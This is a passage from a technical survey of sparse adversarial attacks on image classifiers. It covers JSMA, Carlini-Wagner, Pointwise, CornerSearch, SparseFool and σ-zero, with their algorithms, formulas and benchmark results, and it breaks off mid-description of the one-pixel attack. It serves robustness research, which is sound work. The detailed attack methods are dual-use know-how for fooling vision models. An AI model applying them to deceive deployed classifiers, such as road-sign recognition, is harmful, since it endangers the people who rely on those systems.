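Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, introduced JSMA, the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack. It looks for the fewest pixels that make a network choose a particular class t. The Jacobian is a table of derivatives. For each class j and pixel i it contains ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the score of class j rises as pixel i gets brighter. The saliency of a pixel is:

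S(i) = ∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ × |Σ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ|, where the sum runs over all classes j other than t

This formula applies only if the first factor is positive and the sum is negative; otherwise S(i) is 0. A high S(i) means that brightening the pixel raises the target class's output and lowers the combined output of the other classes.

Very few single pixels meet both conditions, so JSMA scores pairs. For pixels p and q, α is the sum of their two derivatives for the target class, and β is the sum of their derivatives for all the other classes. JSMA picks the pair with the largest −αβ among those with α > 0 and β < 0. In an example from the paper, one pixel has a target derivative of 5 and a sum of 0.1 for the other classes, while a second has −0.5 and −6. Neither qualifies alone, but together they have α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, which gives a score of 26.55.

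A 784-pixel image has 306,936 pairs of pixels. Scoring a pair takes a little arithmetic and no extra run of the network, so each round requires computing one Jacobian and scanning the pairs. JSMA then sets the two chosen pixels to full brightness, removes them from the search and never restores their original values. It stops when the network classifies the image as class t, when no pixels remain, or when it reaches a limit on changed pixels. With a limit of 14.5% of the pixels, it can run for up to 56 rounds.

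Papernot and colleagues ran the attack on 30,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, with each of the nine wrong classes as a target. It succeeded in 97.1% of the 270,000 attempts and took less than a second per image. Successful attempts changed 32 pixels on average. A version that darkened pixels succeeded in 64.7% of 9,000 attempts.

The saliency formula has two weaknesses that raise these counts. First, it doesn't account for how far a pixel can still move. A pixel at 0.9 can brighten by only 0.1, yet it scores as well as a black pixel with the same derivatives. For a linear model, this amounts to sorting features by weight instead of gain, so JSMA can miss the minimum that sorting by gain would find. Second, the formula treats all non-target classes alike. Carlini and Wagner point out that if a pixel raises the target's score by 10 and that of the least likely class by 15, JSMA won't brighten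 it, although the least likely class may have no chance of being predicted.

JSMA's search over pairs is infeasible on large images. A 299 by 299 colour image has 268,203 entries, which JSMA treats separately, so it would have to score about 36 billion pairs per round. Carlini and Wagner tried scoring single entries instead, but the success rate fell drastically, so they recorded JSMA as always failing on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

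### Carlini and Wagner: taking pixels away

Their own l0 attack begins with every pixel in an allowed set. Each round first solves an easier problem, the smallest change in Euclidean distance that reaches class t using only allowed pixels:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c × max(highest score among the other classes − score of t, 0)

A change of variables keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. The attack starts with c at about 10⁻⁴ and doubles it until the search reaches class t. If c passes 10¹⁰ without success, the round fails.

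After each success, the attack computes the gradient g of the second term at the altered image. Multiplying pixel i's gradient gᵢ by its change δᵢ estimates how much that pixel contributes to the flip. The attack restores the pixel with the smallest contribution to its original value and permanently removes it from the allowed set. (The paper's formula picks the smallest gᵢδᵢ, but helpful changes make this product negative, so the rule only makes sense if it compares absolute values.) Removing the pixel that changed least is simpler, but it led to 1.5 times as many altered pixels.

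The loop ends when the Euclidean attack fails. If each round removes one pixel, going from 784 pixels to 16 takes 768 rounds, each requiring a full optimisation. Carlini and Wagner reduce the computation by starting each optimisation from the previous solution, which usually needs little adjustment after one pixel is removed. Their attack still ran 2 to 10 times slower than their optimised version of JSMA.

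They compared the two attacks on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes. The ranges for JSMA cover two versions, one that takes derivatives of the network's logits and another that takes derivatives of its final probabilities.

| Target class | Removal, MNIST | JSMA, MNIST | Removal, CIFAR-10 | JSMA, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
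| easiest to reach | 8.5 | 17–20 | 5.9 | 20–25 |
| chosen at random | 16 | 45–56 | 13 | 58–110 |
| hardest to reach | 33 | 100–180 | 24 | 150–240 |

These counts are means. The MNIST columns are easier to compare because greyscale images have one channel per pixel, so counting pixels or channels gives the same number. The CIFAR-10 model also misclassified about a fifth of its images before any attack, which lowers its average in the easiest case because those images need no change. On ImageNet, the removal attack always succeeded, changing an average of 48 pixels when any wrong class would do, 410 for a random target and 5,200 for the least likely class.

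The attack also settled a dispute about defensive distillation, a defence that trains a network to be extremely confident in its answers. Distillation had cut JSMA's success rate on MNIST from 91% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner found that it made the logits roughly a hundred times larger, so the probabilities barely responded to small changes and their gradients often rounded to exactly zero. Their removal attack uses the logits instead, and it succeeded on every image against the distilled network. It changed an average of 19 pixels to reach a random target class on MNIST, compared with 16 on an ordinary network. Distillation had therefore kept JSMA from finding small changes that still existed.

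Carlini and Wagner describe the final set of pixels as "minimal (but possibly not minimum)", but it may not even be subset-minimal. The loop stops when the Euclidean attack fails without the pixel with the smallest estimated contribution, and it doesn't try removing any of the others. The attack can also fail when a solution exists.

### The Pointwise attack: restoring pixels one at a time

A clean-up step can test every remaining pixel. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) built the Pointwise attack around such a step in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*. The attack needs only the model's label. It adds black and white pixels to the image until the label changes, then goes through the altered pixels and restores each one if the image stays misclassified. It repeats these passes, since restoring one pixel may make it possible to restore another, and stops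 when a pass restores none.

The stopping rule guarantees that undoing any single remaining change, while keeping the others, would reverse the flip. It doesn't guarantee that the set of changes is the smallest possible, or even that it is subset-minimal, meaning that no smaller subset of it would flip the decision. For example, suppose a score starts at −1 and the decision flips above 0. Changing a adds 2. Changing b or c alone subtracts 3, but changing both has no effect. Changing all three flips the decision and undoing any one of them reverses it, yet changing a alone is enough.

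| Changes in place | Score | Decision flips |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 1 | yes |
| b, c | −1 | no |
| a, c | −2 | no |
| a, b | −2 | no |
| a | 1 | yes |

If the noise happens to change all three, the Pointwise attack stops there, because undoing any one change restores the original decision. Changing a alone would flip the decision, but finding this requires undoing b and c together, and the attack undoes only one change at a time. Carlini and Wagner's loop can avoid this problem because it recomputes the remaining values in every round, so b can return to its original value when c does. Even a subset-minimal set may be larger than the smallest set that flips the decision, as in the first worked example.

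The clean-up removes many of the changes. On an ordinary MNIST network, salt-and-pepper noise alone needed a median of 44 pixels, while the Pointwise attack, run ten times per image, needed 9. Surprisingly, a network that Aleksander Madry and colleagues had trained to withstand small changes to every pixel had a median of 4, the lowest of the six models tested. Schott and colleagues' own model, which compares an image with what it has learned about each digit, had a median of 22, or 36 in a version that first turns each pixel black or white. These medians are upper bounds, since another attack might need fewer pixels, so the 4 is firm evidence of weakness, but the 22 and 36 are less firm evidence of strength.

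### CornerSearch: single-pixel tests, then combinations

Croce and Hein object to adding or removing pixels step by step, because a poor early choice can spoil the later ones. Their CornerSearch attack instead ranks pixel changes once, on the original image. It needs the model's scores but not its gradients, and any wrong class counts as success.

CornerSearch first tries each pixel at extreme values, which are black and white for a greyscale image and the eight corners of the colour cube (each channel at 0 or 1) for a colour image. That takes 1,568 model evaluations for an MNIST digit and 8,192 for a CIFAR-10 photograph. If any of these changes flips the decision, the search stops, since one pixel is the fewest that can be changed.

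Otherwise, CornerSearch sorts the single-pixel changes by how far each one raised a given wrong class relative to the current class. It makes one list per wrong class and one for whichever wrong class comes closest. From the top N entries of a list it draws k changes and applies them together. The chance of drawing the entry with rank i is:

P(i) = (2N − 2i + 1) / N²

This is the same as picking two ranks at random and keeping the better one. With N = 100, the top entry comes up in 1.99% of draws and the last in 0.01%, and three quarters of the draws fall in the top half. Two draws can land on the same pixel, so a candidate can change fewer than k pixels.

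The search starts at k = 2 and tries 1,000 candidates from each list before it moves on to k + 1. Ten classes give ten lists, so each value of k requires up to 10,000 evaluations. Croce and Hein stopped at k = 50, which limits the total to 498,192 evaluations for a CIFAR-10 image. Finding a two-pixel change that flips the decision takes at most 18,192 evaluations. The candidates are independent, so the model can process them in large batches.

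They tested several attacks on the first 1,000 test images of each dataset, all against the same type of network:

| Attack | MNIST: success, median pixels | CIFAR-10: success, median pixels | Seconds per image (MNIST, CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 99.6%, 46 | 100%, 47 | not given |
| Carlini-Wagner | 87.9%, 44 | 100%, 11 | 300, 283 |
| Pointwise, 10 runs | 92.35%, 8 | 100%, 3 | 21, 22 |
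| CornerSearch | 97.38%, 7 | 99.56%, 2 | 9.8, 3.6 |

CornerSearch fails partly because it is limited to changing 50 pixels. Its random draws matter little, since ten repeated runs gave the same medians. On CIFAR-10, the median successful attack changes 2 pixels. A correctly classified image needs at least one changed pixel, so at least half of the successful attacks use at most one pixel more than the true minimum.

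Carlini and Wagner's attack did far worse on MNIST in Croce and Hein's tests than in its original paper, where it always succeeded. Croce and Hein used a different implementation and network, and they accepted any wrong class instead of requiring a chosen one, which ought to have made the task easier. I would not read much into pixel counts compared across papers.

CornerSearch is slow on larger images. Croce and Hein also attacked 89 correctly classified photographs from a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. CornerSearch succeeded on 93.26% of them, changing a median of 50 of the 50,176 pixels, but it took 953 seconds per image. The single-pixel tests alone need 401,408 evaluations per image.

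### Keeping the changes hard to see

Pixels at the corners of the colour cube stand out. A variant called σ-CornerSearch therefore limits each pixel according to its surroundings. For each colour channel, it measures how much the values vary between the pixel and its two horizontal neighbours, and does the same vertically. It takes the smaller of the two standard deviations, and σ is the square root of that. The only changes it tests for a colour pixel are:

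new value = (1 ± κσ) × old value, in all three channels at once

A greyscale pixel instead moves up or down by κσ, where the constant κ sets the overall strength of the change. In a patch of flat colour, or along a straight horizontal or vertical edge, σ is 0 and the pixel can't change. Elsewhere the pixel gets lighter or darker and roughly keeps its colour. For colour images, the first stage also takes a quarter of the computation, because each pixel has two options instead of eight.

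The restriction makes the attack much less effective. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, plain CornerSearch left only 2.2% of images correctly classified when it could change up to 10 pixels. The hidden version left 52.4%, even though it could change up to 100.

### Where greedy choices go wrong

A toy network from Papernot and colleagues shows how a greedy search can overlook a useful input. They trained it to compute AND, so its output should be near 1 only when both inputs are near 1. Starting from (1, 0), raising the second input to 1 flips the output. The output stays flat at first, then jumps from 0.11 when the second input is 0.37 to 0.95 when it is 0.43. The derivative at 0 is close to zero, so a gradient-based ranking gives little reason to choose this input. CornerSearch would find it at once because it tests the whole change from 0 to 1.

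From (0, 0), both inputs have to change, and single-pixel tests fail too. In a real image, two such pixels would rank low on CornerSearch's list and might never enter the top 100. JSMA scores pairs, but it does so by adding two separate derivatives. When both are near zero, so is their sum, and the score can't detect an effect that needs both pixels. The Pointwise attack has a better chance, since its initial noise may change both pixels and the clean-up will then keep them. Carlini and Wagner's attack must first follow gradients to a point where both have changed. But as the first section's examples showed, removal can also discard the better set.

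How often do gradients mislead on real networks? *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) gives both a bound and measurements. If one pixel changes by v, and λ limits how fast the gradient can vary along the way, then:

|actual change in margin − change the gradient predicts| ≤ λ‖v‖² / 2

Making a step 10 times smaller cuts the gradient's predicted effect by a factor of 10 but the possible error by a factor of 100, so gradients work well for attacks that change every pixel slightly. A sparse attack may change a pixel from black to white, and then the error can be larger than the predicted effect. The error bound doesn't account for the kinks in ReLU networks, so the measurements are stronger evidence than the bound.

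Partway through a search that changes a fixed number of pixels, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of adding a pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28 across nine CIFAR-10 models trained for robustness. On five ImageNet models, it ranged from −0.21 to 0.04. For two of these, the top 0.1% of pixels by gradient were predicted to lower the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but they raised it by 0.02 to 0.05.

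Gradients were better at choosing which pixels to remove than which to add. On four robust ImageNet models, the rank correlation with the true effect was 0.63 to 0.65 for removals and 0.06 to 0.12 for additions. The removal score is the same slope-times-change product that Carlini and Wagner use, which may help explain why their attack beat JSMA. This evidence is indirect, because their loop starts with small changes to many pixels rather than large changes to a few. The removal ranking was also better on only five of the nine robust CIFAR-10 models, and on two models trained against sparse attacks, both rankings correlated negatively with the true effect.

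Interactions between pixels seemed to be a smaller problem. The effect of swapping one pixel for another was almost exactly the sum of the effects of adding one and removing the other separately, with correlations of 0.95 to 1.00. This suggests that strong interactions are uncommon at those points in the search, but a sample of swaps could easily miss a few rare pairs that matter only together.

Results can depend heavily on the choice of attack. When up to 15 pixels could be changed, Madry's MNIST network still classified 60% of images correctly under a gradient attack from Croce and Hein's paper, but none under CornerSearch.

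### Later attacks and smaller counts

The pixel counts above are now out of date. *GreedyFool* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2020) selects the pixel with the largest gradient, adjusts all the chosen pixels together and recomputes the gradient before adding another. Once the decision flips, it tries to drop pixels, starting with the one that changed least, and rescales the rest after each removal. On CIFAR-10 it needed a median of 4 pixels. JSMA's median was 13 in the same test and 47 in Croce and Hein's earlier one. On ImageNet, where JSMA was too slow to run, GreedyFool's median was 27.

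*Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) describes a method for bounding robustness from above and below. On CIFAR-10, the method changed an average of 2.62 pixels, fewer than JSMA or Carlini and Wagner's attack on the same networks. CornerSearch later averaged a similar 2.75 pixels on a different network.

Newer searches include σ-zero, which minimises a smooth approximation of the number of changes, and Sparse-RS and sPGD, which work within a fixed number of pixels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compares its attack with these newer searches but runs none of the three older ones. It also tests GreedyPixel, a recent greedy method that fixes the order of the pixels using the gradient at the original image. With 20 pixels, GreedyPixel failed on 48% to 69% of images across the nine robust CIFAR-10 models. The paper's own attack,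 which can swap out earlier choices and checks every swap against the true loss, failed on 3% to 12%.

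## Replacing the count with a smoother function: SparseFool and σ-zero

Gradient descent moves each variable a little in the direction that lowers a function. The l0 count gives no such direction, because shrinking one entry of the perturbation from 0.4 to 0.3 leaves the count unchanged. The count drops by one only when the entry reaches exactly 0, and its slope is 0 wherever it is defined. Gradient descent on a weighted sum of a loss and the count therefore follows only the slope of the loss, whatever the weight. Greedy attacks avoid this problem by picking pixels one or two at a time. The alternative is to replace the count with a function that has a useful slope and still favours few changes.

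### Why l1 distance gives few changes

The usual replacement is the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. Shrinking an entry of 0.01 by a small amount lowers the l1 norm as much as shrinking an entry of 0.9 by the same amount. With squared Euclidean distance, the same reduction lowers the distance less when the entry is smaller, so small entries tend to stay non-zero.

Suppose a linear score must rise by 1.2 to flip a decision, and three features have weights of 4, 2 and 1. The smallest l1 change puts everything on the feature with the largest weight, while the smallest Euclidean change spreads over all three in proportion to their weights:

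| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | l1 norm | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest l1 change | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Smallest Euclidean change | 0.229 | 0.114 | 0.057 | 0.4 | 0.262 |

Limits on the feature values complicate this. If features range from 0 to 1 and feature 1 starts at 0.9, it can rise by only 0.1. An attack that computes the change of 0.3 and then clips the result to 1 raises the score by 0.4 instead of 1.2, so the decision doesn't flip.

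Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018), in *SparseFool*, measured how much clipping reduces an attack's success rate. They modified DeepFool to use l1 distance. DeepFool is an attack that repeatedly approximates the classifier by a linear one and steps to the nearest point on the approximate boundary. Against a network trained on ImageNet, the l1 version flipped almost every decision by changing an average of 0.037% of the pixels, but it ignored the limits on pixel values. Clipping the values to the valid range cut the success rate to 13%, and clipping during the search instead of afterwards didn't help. Clipping affects dense attacks much less because they change each pixel only slightly.

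SparseFool builds the limits into its linear solver. The solver moves the feature with the largest weight as far as necessary. If that feature reaches its limit first, the solver leaves it there and moves the feature with the next largest weight. In the example, feature 1 rises by 0.1. If feature 2 starts at 0.3, it then rises by 0.4 to add the remaining 0.8. The total change of 0.5 is the smallest possible in l1, but it changes two features. Raising feature 2 alone from 0.3 to 0.9 would also add 1.2, so the l1 solution changes more features than necessary, as it did in the first section's example.

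### SparseFool's loop

A neural network isn't linear, but its decision boundary tends to be fairly flat near ordinary images. SparseFool relies on this in each round:

1. It runs the Euclidean version of DeepFool to find a nearby point on the boundary.
2. At that point, it subtracts the gradient of the old class's score from the gradient of the new class's score. The result is perpendicular to the boundary and supplies the weights for a flat approximation.
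3. The linear solver moves the image to this flat boundary, one entry at a time.
4. If the network's label has changed, the attack stops. Otherwise it starts another round from the altered image.

One round would be enough if the boundary were flat everywhere. But a sparse change moves a few entries a long way, as the Euclidean distances in the table above suggest, and the image may land where the real boundary has curved away. SparseFool can therefore aim past the boundary. Aiming further past it makes the attack faster and more likely to succeed, but changes more pixels.

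Modas and colleagues compared it with JSMA and with the one-pixel attack, a slow evolutionary search whose pixel budget they raised by one until it succeeded. They ran the evolutionary search on only 100 images. The table gives the median share of pixels changed and the average time per image:

| Dataset and network | SparseFool | JSMA | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 1.66%, 0.14 s | 4.85%, 0.66 s | 9.43%, 310 s |
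| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 1.07%, 0.34 s | 2.25%, 6.3 s | 0.15%, 103 s |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1.27%, 0.69 s | 3.91%, 8.7 s | 0.20%, 167 s |

On CIFAR-10, 1.07% of the pixels is about 11 and 0.15% is one or two. SparseFool was hundreds of times faster than the evolutionary search, but it typically changed several times as many pixels as necessary. Modas and colleagues accept this trade-off, writing that the solution is often suboptimal because the attack solves an l1 problem on a linear approximation rather than the original counting problem.

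Neither competing method was practical on ImageNet, where SparseFool flipped every decision in 5 to 10 seconds per image by changing 0.14% to 0.29% of the pixels. Setting the same number of randomly chosen entries to their extreme values flipped only 10% to 18% of decisions, so the choice of pixels clearly mattered. In a test on 100 images, letting each value change by more than about 25 of the 255 brightness levels hardly reduced the number of pixels needed.

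### A smoother count

σ-zero, the attack by Cinà and colleagues, replaces the l0 count with:

Σ dᵢ² / (dᵢ² + σ)

The constant σ is 0.001 by default. An unchanged entry contributes 0, and an entry that has changed by much more than √σ, or about 0.03, contributes nearly 1. For the perturbation (0.5, 0.1, 0.01, 0), the contributions and slopes are:

| Entry | Contribution | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.996 | 0.016 |
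| 0.1 | 0.909 | 1.65 |
| 0.01 | 0.091 | 16.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total is about 2.0, while the true count is 3. Under the l1 norm, all three non-zero entries would have a slope of 1. The slope of this function is steep for small changes and almost flat for large ones. This is closer to how a count behaves, since changing an already changed pixel further doesn't raise the count.

The slope becomes small again very close to zero, so gradient descent shrinks many entries without removing them. When Cinà and colleagues relied on the smooth formula alone to remove entries, the median perturbation changed more than 3,000 of the 3,072 entries in a CIFAR-10 image. The attack therefore needs a separate step that sets small entries to exactly 0.

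### The σ-zero algorithm

The attack minimises the loss plus the smooth count divided by the number of features. It starts with no changes, a step size of 1 and a threshold of 0.3, and by default runs for 1,000 rounds:

1. Compute the gradient of the objective and divide it by its largest absolute entry, so that the largest entry becomes 1 or −1.
2. Move the perturbation against this gradient by the step size, and clip the image to valid pixel values.
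3. Set every entry of the perturbation that is smaller than the threshold to 0.
4. Reduce the step size slightly.
5. If the model now misclassifies the image, raise the threshold by 1% of the step size. Otherwise, lower it by the same amount.
6. If the model misclassifies the image and fewer entries have changed than in the best result so far, save the perturbation.

In the first round, the smooth count has a slope of 0 everywhere, so the loss alone determines the direction. The threshold keeps an entry only if its gradient is at least 30% of the largest and it has room to move by 0.3, whereas JSMA does not account for how much room a pixel has.

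Once the model misclassifies the image, the loss is 0 and only the smooth count has a slope. Dividing by 3,072 makes that slope tiny, but step 1 scales it back up. The search then alternates between removing changes until the flip fails and lowering the loss until the flip returns. An entry at 0 can move by at most one step size per round, so it can re-enter only while the step size is at least as large as the threshold. Late in a run, the search can therefore remove entries more easily than bring in better ones.

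Cinà and colleagues switched off parts of the algorithm on two CIFAR-10 models. (The paper labels them C10 and C5, but the figures match its main results for C3 and C4, which other researchers had trained against l1 attacks.)

| Version | Median entries changed, C3 | Median entries changed, C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full algorithm | 32 | 20 |
| Threshold fixed at its starting value | 32 | 21 |
| No rescaling of the gradient | 65 | 46 |
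| Fixed threshold and no rescaling | 505 | 144 |
| No threshold | 3,070 | 3,068 |

Most of the sparsity comes from setting small entries to 0. Raising and lowering the threshold helps a lot if the gradient isn't rescaled, but hardly at all if it is.

### Results against other minimum-norm attacks

The main experiment used the full test sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Every attack had access to the model's gradients and ran for up to 1,000 iterations with its default settings. An attack succeeded if it caused any wrong label. A failed attack counted as an infinitely large change, and an image that the model already misclassified counted as a change of 0.

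The table covers three of the models. M1 is an MNIST network and C1 is a CIFAR-10 network, both trained to resist small changes spread over the whole image. I1 is an ordinary ImageNet network. Each cell gives the median number of changed entries and the average time per image.

| Attack | Method | M1 | C1 | I1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic-Net | l1-based penalty | 49, 0.47 s | 90, 1.9 s | 460, 4.1 s |
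| PDPGD | other relaxations of the count | 38, 0.23 s | 63, 0.64 s | not run |
| VFGA | random noise on selected entries | 27, 0.05 s | 24, 0.59 s | 14, 1.2 s |
| FMN | quick gradient steps, adaptable to several norms | 29, 0.21 s | 26, 0.59 s | 12, 0.73 s |
| Brendel-Bethge | follows the decision boundary | 18, 0.90 s | mostly failed | not run |
| Brendel-Bethge, started from a misclassified image | follows the decision boundary | 19, 0.77 s | 16, 4.7 s | 7, 232 s |
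| σ-zero | smooth count and threshold | 16, 0.31 s | 11, 0.73 s | 5, 1.2 s |

The Brendel-Bethge attack starts at a misclassified image far from the original and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. On C1 it usually failed to find a starting point, but it did well when the researchers supplied one. σ-zero still changed about a third fewer entries on C1 and was six times faster. On I1 it was almost 200 times faster. On M1 the difference in changed entries was smaller, with 16 for σ-zero and 18 for Brendel-Bethge.

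σ-zero's lead depends partly on how long the attacks run. With 100 iterations instead of 1,000, it still flipped every decision, but the Brendel-Bethge attack with a supplied starting point had a smaller median on five of the ten CIFAR-10 models. It took roughly four to ten times as long on those models, so σ-zero remained the better choice for anyone short of time.

Medians can also hide differences between attacks. On two of the ImageNet models, every attack had a median of 0 because those models misclassified at least half of the photographs before any attack.

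### Was the comparison fair to SparseFool?

SparseFool performed very poorly in the same experiment. On C1 it succeeded on only 56% of images, and the median number of changed entries was 3,072, which is every entry in the image.

The choice of unit explains very little of this. Modas and colleagues counted pixels, whereas this experiment counted entries, which can at most triple the count. On greyscale MNIST the two units are the same, yet SparseFool's median on M1 was 469 of 784 pixels, compared with about 13 on the network in its original tests. Robust training doesn't explain the result either, because SparseFool did just as badly on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Modas and colleagues had found that it succeeded every time on that kind of network by changing about 1% of the pixels.

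The most likely explanation is a problem with the implementation or its settings. Rounding errors could contribute, since an l0 count includes even a change of one billionth. The paper's appendix shows four randomly chosen images for C1, in which SparseFool changed 12, 6, 3 and 13 entries and σ-zero changed 9, 5, 1 and 4. These examples probably reflect the difference between the two methods better than the counts of 3,072 and 11 do. σ-zero still changed fewer entries in all four, and the evolutionary search had already shown that SparseFool's changes were much larger than necessary.

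A proper comparison in pixels would also need a version of σ-zero that minimises the number of changed pixels. The formula could easily be adapted by replacing dᵢ² with the sum of the squared changes in a pixel's three channels, and the threshold could apply to whole pixels. Cinà and colleagues don't test such a version.

### Models trained against sparse attacks

Cinà and colleagues also attacked two CIFAR-10 networks, C11 and C12, that other researchers had trained specifically to resist l0 attacks. With its default settings, σ-zero did badly:

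| Attack | Median entries changed, C11 | Median entries changed, C12 |
|---|---|---|
| σ-zero, default settings | 144 | 187 |
| FMN | 32 | 26 |
| σ-zero, σ = 1 and starting threshold 0.1 | 27 | 22 |

The paper presents σ-zero as an attack that needs no time-consuming tuning. A wide range of settings did give similar results on most of its models, but not on these two. Someone who ran only the default version would have concluded that these two networks were about five to eight times harder to flip than they are now known to be.

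The better setting, σ = 1, is strange because it makes the formula look more like squared distance than a count. An entry that changes by 0.1 contributes 0.01, and one that changes by 1 contributes 0.5. The threshold therefore presumably supplied nearly all of the sparsity. It is unclear why the default failed. Misleading gradients may have contributed, since gradients ranked pixels worse than chance in other measurements on models trained against sparse attacks.

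### The optimiser matters as well as the norm

Zhong and Liu cite earlier research showing that an l1 limit doesn't guarantee sparse changes. A February 2026 comparison by Duhme, Eilers and Jiang, *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, suggests that sparsity also depends on how an attack searches within the limit. They attacked nine image-recognition architectures on four datasets, using lp norms with p between 1 and 2, and set the size of each attack so that it cut a model's accuracy to a third of its normal level.

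For a linear model with no limits on pixel values, the most effective change under an lp limit alters each feature in proportion to its weight raised to the power 1/(p − 1). With weights of 4, 2 and 1, the changes are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1 for p = 2 and 16 : 4 : 1 for p = 1.5. For p = 1.01, the power is 100, and the second feature changes by about 10⁻³⁰ times as much as the first. An attack with p = 1.01 should therefore behave almost exactly like an l1 attack and, if anything, be slightly less sparse.

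Duhme and colleagues found the opposite. They compared l1-APGD, a projected-gradient attack for the l1 norm, with AFW, a method that avoids projection and needs p above 1. On most models, AFW with p = 1.01 changed fewer pixels than l1-APGD, whether or not the models had undergone adversarial training. One sentence in the paper mistakenly states the reverse, but the rest of its analysis agrees with this result. The tiny difference in p can hardly explain this, so the optimiser is the likely cause. Both attacks take many steps, and the pixels with the steepest slopes differ from step to step, so the final count depends on how each method combines its steps.

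Adversarial training made both attacks less sparse, and with p near 1 they altered almost the whole image on some models. However, both attacks are designed to maximise loss within a fixed l1 or lp distance, not to minimise the number of pixels changed, so these figures don't show how few pixels would have been enough.

The study also found that sparsity peaked at around p = 1.3, not p = 1. But it measured sparsity with the Gini index and the Hoyer measure, which depend on how unevenly an attack distributes its changes. An attack can score well on both while altering every pixel, as long as most alterations are tiny.

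### Starting from a dense change

σ-zero begins with an unaltered image. Lin, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Adversarial Examples via Sparse Adversarial Attack*, begin at the other end. They first run I-FGSM, a fast gradient attack that changes nearly every pixel by a small amount, and then reduce the number of changes. To make this possible with gradients, they rewrite the perturbation in terms of new variables that approximate the l0 problem, and use a loss that rewards misclassification and penalises changed pixels at the same time. Their reasoning is that a dense attack changes far more than it needs to, so much of it can go without losing the flip. Carlini and Wagner's removal attack rests on a similar idea, but it discards pixels one by one.

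In the paper's opening example, I-FGSM changes 150,523 values in a photograph, an earlier sparse attack called BruSLeAttack changes 425, and the new attack changes 4. The new attack takes 3.9 seconds and BruSLeAttack takes 36.9. The paper calls these values pixels, but its percentages are only consistent with a total of about 150,000, the number of entries in a 224 by 224 colour image. BruSLeAttack works without gradients, which makes its task harder. One picture chosen as an illustration can't establish how the two attacks compare in general, but it does show that 425 was at least 100 times the minimum for that photograph.

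Lin and colleagues argue that a dense starting point makes the search more likely to reach the global optimum. That may be true, but it doesn't help anyone verify that a solution is the global optimum.

### Why these counts are only upper bounds

If changing 11 entries flips the classifier's decision, the minimum is at most 11. It could be lower, because these searches minimise a smoother function instead of the count, and gradient descent may not find even that function's minimum.

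When two changes both flip the decision, the smooth formula can give the lower score to the one that alters more entries. With σ = 0.001, changing one entry by 1 scores 0.999, while changing two entries by 0.03 each scores 0.947. Making σ much smaller corrects the order but flattens the slope at 0.03, which brings back the original problem with the count. σ-zero's threshold will often remove such small entries, but the ones left aren't guaranteed to be the best choice. The algorithm also never checks whether any remaining entry could be dropped without losing the flip, so its result may not even be subset-minimal.

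Cinà and colleagues provide direct evidence that some of their counts were too high. With 1,000 iterations, σ-zero flipped 77.1% of C1's decisions using at most 24 entries, counting images the model already misclassified. With 5,000 iterations the figure rose to 80.9%, so the shorter run had missed some small flips. A random search that used no gradients and had a fixed budget of 24 entries reached 82.9% in a comparable run.

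This makes it risky to read a higher count as greater robustness. When Modas and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 they had trained against small changes to every pixel, the median share of pixels SparseFool changed rose from 1.27% to 2.44%. The trained network may need more changed pixels, or SparseFool may be worse at finding the right ones on it. Only a lower bound on the minimum number of changed pixels could distinguish the two explanations.

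## Attacks with a fixed number of pixels: from one pixel to guided random search

Most robustness tests fix a budget of k pixels and count how many images the model still gets right, rather than looking for the smallest change to each image. Robust accuracy at k is the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly and that an attack fails to flip by changing at most k pixels. *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) defines its complement, robust error, as the share of inputs whose l0 ball of radius k contains at least one input that the model misclassifies.

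A fixed pixel limit is convenient because an attack can stop at its first success instead of trimming the change, and testers can combine attacks by counting an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Some real faults also affect only a limited number of pixels. Song, GO and colleagues (2026), in *SegPAR*, mention dead pixels in a sensor and stickers on road signs when they extend sparse attacks to models that label every pixel of an image.

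Repeating the test with several budgets gives a curve of accuracy against k. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports such figures for an early version of its attack, GRS, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images per network:

| Network trained to resist | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 15 | k = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small changes to every pixel | 45.2% | 22.5% | 9.5% | 0.4% |
| changes of small Euclidean size | 59.6% | 32.1% | 14.3% | 0.5% |
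| changes to a few pixels | 71.2% | 57.3% | 45.9% | 19.7% |

At k = 0 the curve shows ordinary accuracy. With a perfect attack it could only fall as k grows, because a larger budget includes every smaller change. Its height at k would be the share of images that need more than k changed pixels, and the drop between two budgets would be the share whose minimum lies between them. On the first network, about 23% of the images would need 6 to 10 pixels. The curve reaches 50% at the median minimum, which is below 5 pixels on the first network and between 10 and 15 on the third. A real attack misses some flips, so a measured curve lies on or above the true one.

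How models compare also depends on k. The first two networks are 14 points apart at k = 5 but almost equal at k = 30, where nearly every image flips on both.

### One pixel

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, used the smallest possible budget. They describe a change by five numbers, the pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values, and search for good ones by differential evolution. The search starts with 400 random candidates. In each generation it makes 400 new ones by combining three existing candidates:

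new candidate = c₁ + 0.5 × (c₂ − c₃)

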